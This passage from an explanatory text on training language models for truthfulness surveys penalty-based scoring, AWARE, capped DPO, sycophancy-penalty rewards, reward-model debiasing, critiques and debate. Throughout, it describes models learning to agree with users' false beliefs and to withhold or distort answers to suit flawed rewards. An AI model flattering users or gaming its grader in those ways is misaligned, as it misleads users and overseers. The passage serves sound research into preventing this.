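| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.71 |

Ordinary rewards discourage admitting ignorance as strongly as they discourage errors. Adding a penalty for errors encourages the model to admit ignorance, while still encouraging correct answers most. But training can only reinforce replies the model sometimes gives, so this doesn't work if earlier fine-tuning has stopped it from ever saying "I don't know".

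Bhatt and colleagues address this problem during fine-tuning with a method called AWARE. For each training prompt, the model writes several answers and a second language model scores them. If the scores are consistently high, training follows the demonstration as usual. If they are mixed, training puts more weight on the scores. If nearly all are low, the method replaces the demonstration with an expression of uncertainty or a refusal. For the invented potter Ida Holm, a model that kept guessing the wrong home town would learn to say it didn't know, even though the contractor had correctly written Ribe. Scoring the model's answers finds unfamiliar facts without a separate survey of its knowledge.

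Bhatt and colleagues report fewer hallucinations on general and biomedical instructions, and competitive task performance. AWARE still depends on the scoring model, however. If the scoring model treated the equal-time explanation as correct, it would give low scores to a series of correct deflection answers, and AWARE might then teach the model being trained to stop giving them.

The main drawback of penalizing errors is that the model withholds correct answers. Suppose it faces 100 questions and has an 80% chance of being right on each, and that a correct answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer every question, giving 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, it should answer none, which avoids the 20 errors but also withholds the 80 correct answers. That may be preferable when the questions are about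 drug doses, but it makes the model useless for pub quizzes.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the instructions, so that one model can adjust to different levels of risk. They want widely used tests to score answers this way instead of rewarding guesses. This would change the incentive, but models may not be able to follow the instructions. When the researchers stated a 75% threshold, all four leading models they tested still answered too often. Training with varied penalties might teach models to respond better, but only where they can distinguish what they know from what they don't.

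Heavier penalties also make mistakes in the answer key more expensive. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers. A model that is certain of being right would then earn, on average,

```
0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × c
```

At a penalty of 9, the model's expected gain from answering is exactly zero, even when it knows the answer. If the answer key contains the false equal-time explanation of lift, a model that correctly answers that wings deflect air downward loses 9 points every time, whereas under ordinary grading it would only miss a reward. The model would score higher by saying that it doesn't know how wings work.

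### Capping the push towards certainty

Huang and colleagues address overconfidence by changing DPO's loss, not the score for each answer. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing on a pair however wide the gap between its two answers becomes. Their bounded version stops at a cap M:

```
loss = −log σ( min( gap / λ, M ) )
```

Once a pair reaches the cap, widening the gap no longer lowers the loss, so the pair stops influencing training. The cap is 3.8 when the starting model is certain about a prompt and lower when it is less certain. The table compares the two versions in the earlier stress test, which repeatedly trained a Mistral model on the same pairs. The model began with 1,615 confident errors.

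| Passes through the pairs | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, capped | Accuracy, ordinary → capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% → 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% → 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% → 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% → 47.6% |

The paper's main result, 35.3% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO, comes from the eighth pass, where ordinary DPO did worst. After one pass, which is closer to normal practice, the reduction was 2.4% for this model and between 2.4% and 10.8% across four starting models. Most of the benefit comes from preventing new confident errors. After eight passes, the capped model had only 3.5% fewer confident errors than before the experiment began.

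The cap seems to have little downside. The capped model kept its accuracy and scored 62.7% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 61.8% for ordinary DPO. But the cap didn't help Qwen3 8B, whose margins weren't growing out of control. It also didn't keep the Mistral model calibrated. Between the first and tenth passes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 28 to 36 percentage points with the cap and from 28 to 41 without it.

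One reason may be that the cap is high. At the researchers' usual λ of 10, a pair doesn't reach 3.8 until the gap is 38. If a model starts out equally likely to give either of two short answers, a gap of about 7 makes it favor one over the other 99.9% of the time. The cap will therefore seldom restrain short factual answers. It probably acts mostly on long ones, whose gaps add up over hundreds of words.

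Methods that leave training unchanged are not an easy alternative. Huang and colleagues tested five on a Llama model. Telling the model to express uncertainty removed only 5.6% of its confident errors and kept only 65.2% of its correct answers. The best method, which compares the predictions of different layers, removed 8.3% of the errors and kept 97.1% of the correct answers.

### Correcting a biased reward

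Other remedies correct the reward learned from the preference data without changing the data. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They show that subtracting this penalty from the reward for those answers produces a model that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Of all possible models that meet this condition, this one is the closest to the result of ordinary RLHF.

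For a single prompt, the size of the penalty follows from their formula for how traits spread. Here m₁ and m₀ are again the averages of e^(λr) over answers with and without the trait:

```
penalty = (1/λ) · log( m₁ / m₀ )     if m₁ is larger than m₀
penalty = 0                          otherwise
```

In the two-answer example, the penalty is 0.405, which exactly cancels the raters' bias. The model would still give the false answer 30% of the time, whereas ordinary RLHF at λ = 5 would raise this to 76%. The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing answer to the prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't change how RLHF ranks agreeing answers against each other, or correcting answers against each other. The model can therefore still learn to be clearer and better organized.

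This is the least disruptive correction that prevents agreement from rising, but it doesn't lower the 30%. It also requires someone to identify which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. A system that could do this reliably could reward the truth directly. If it did this badly, it would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right, a case Bhattacharjee and colleagues found to be common. The mathematics also assumes that training reaches its exact optimum.

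Fein and colleagues correct the reward model itself after it has been trained. They find the part of its internal activations that tracks an unwanted feature, such as an answer's length, and reduce that part's influence on the score. This needs few labelled examples and no new preference data. The method suits simple biases that a developer has already noticed. For example, reducing a preference for confident wording would remove the equal-time answer's unfair advantage but would not help the reward model detect that the answer is false. The method can also overcorrect, as earlier attempts to remove length bias did.

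### Helping raters check

If raters reward false answers because checking is hard, the most direct remedy is to make checking easier. In the earlier calculation, if 50% of raters noticed the error in the equal-time answer instead of 20%, that answer would win 44% of the time instead of 70%, and training would start to remove the error.

Citations are the simplest aid, because looking up a quoted passage takes a rater less time than searching for one. A program can also confirm that the quotation appears in the source, which catches invented quotations but not genuine ones that mislead, such as the story fragments in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Even an accurate quotation may come from a source that is wrong.

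Critiques address this by pointing out the problem to raters. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. Using critiques therefore adds some work and a new source of error. A critic that wrongly objected to the deflection answer could talk a rater out of choosing it.

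In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a person or another model decides which is right. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested this on questions about stories that the judges couldn't read, although a program verified the debaters' quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The reward model in the disputed reading experiment also had no access to the story, but in these debates the opposing debater had a reason to expose a misleading argument.

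Those debaters had the full story, so the winning side could usually quote something decisive. Debate is likely to help less when neither model knows the answer, because both would be guessing. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, but the benefit was smaller for people who began with sceptical views. Raters who already believe the equal-time explanation may be similarly hard to persuade.

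These aids also take time, so each carefully checked comparison costs more to collect. A developer could reserve them for factual prompts, much as FLAME does with its factuality score, or for pairs on which raters disagree. However, relying on disagreement can miss errors that stem from a misconception the raters share.
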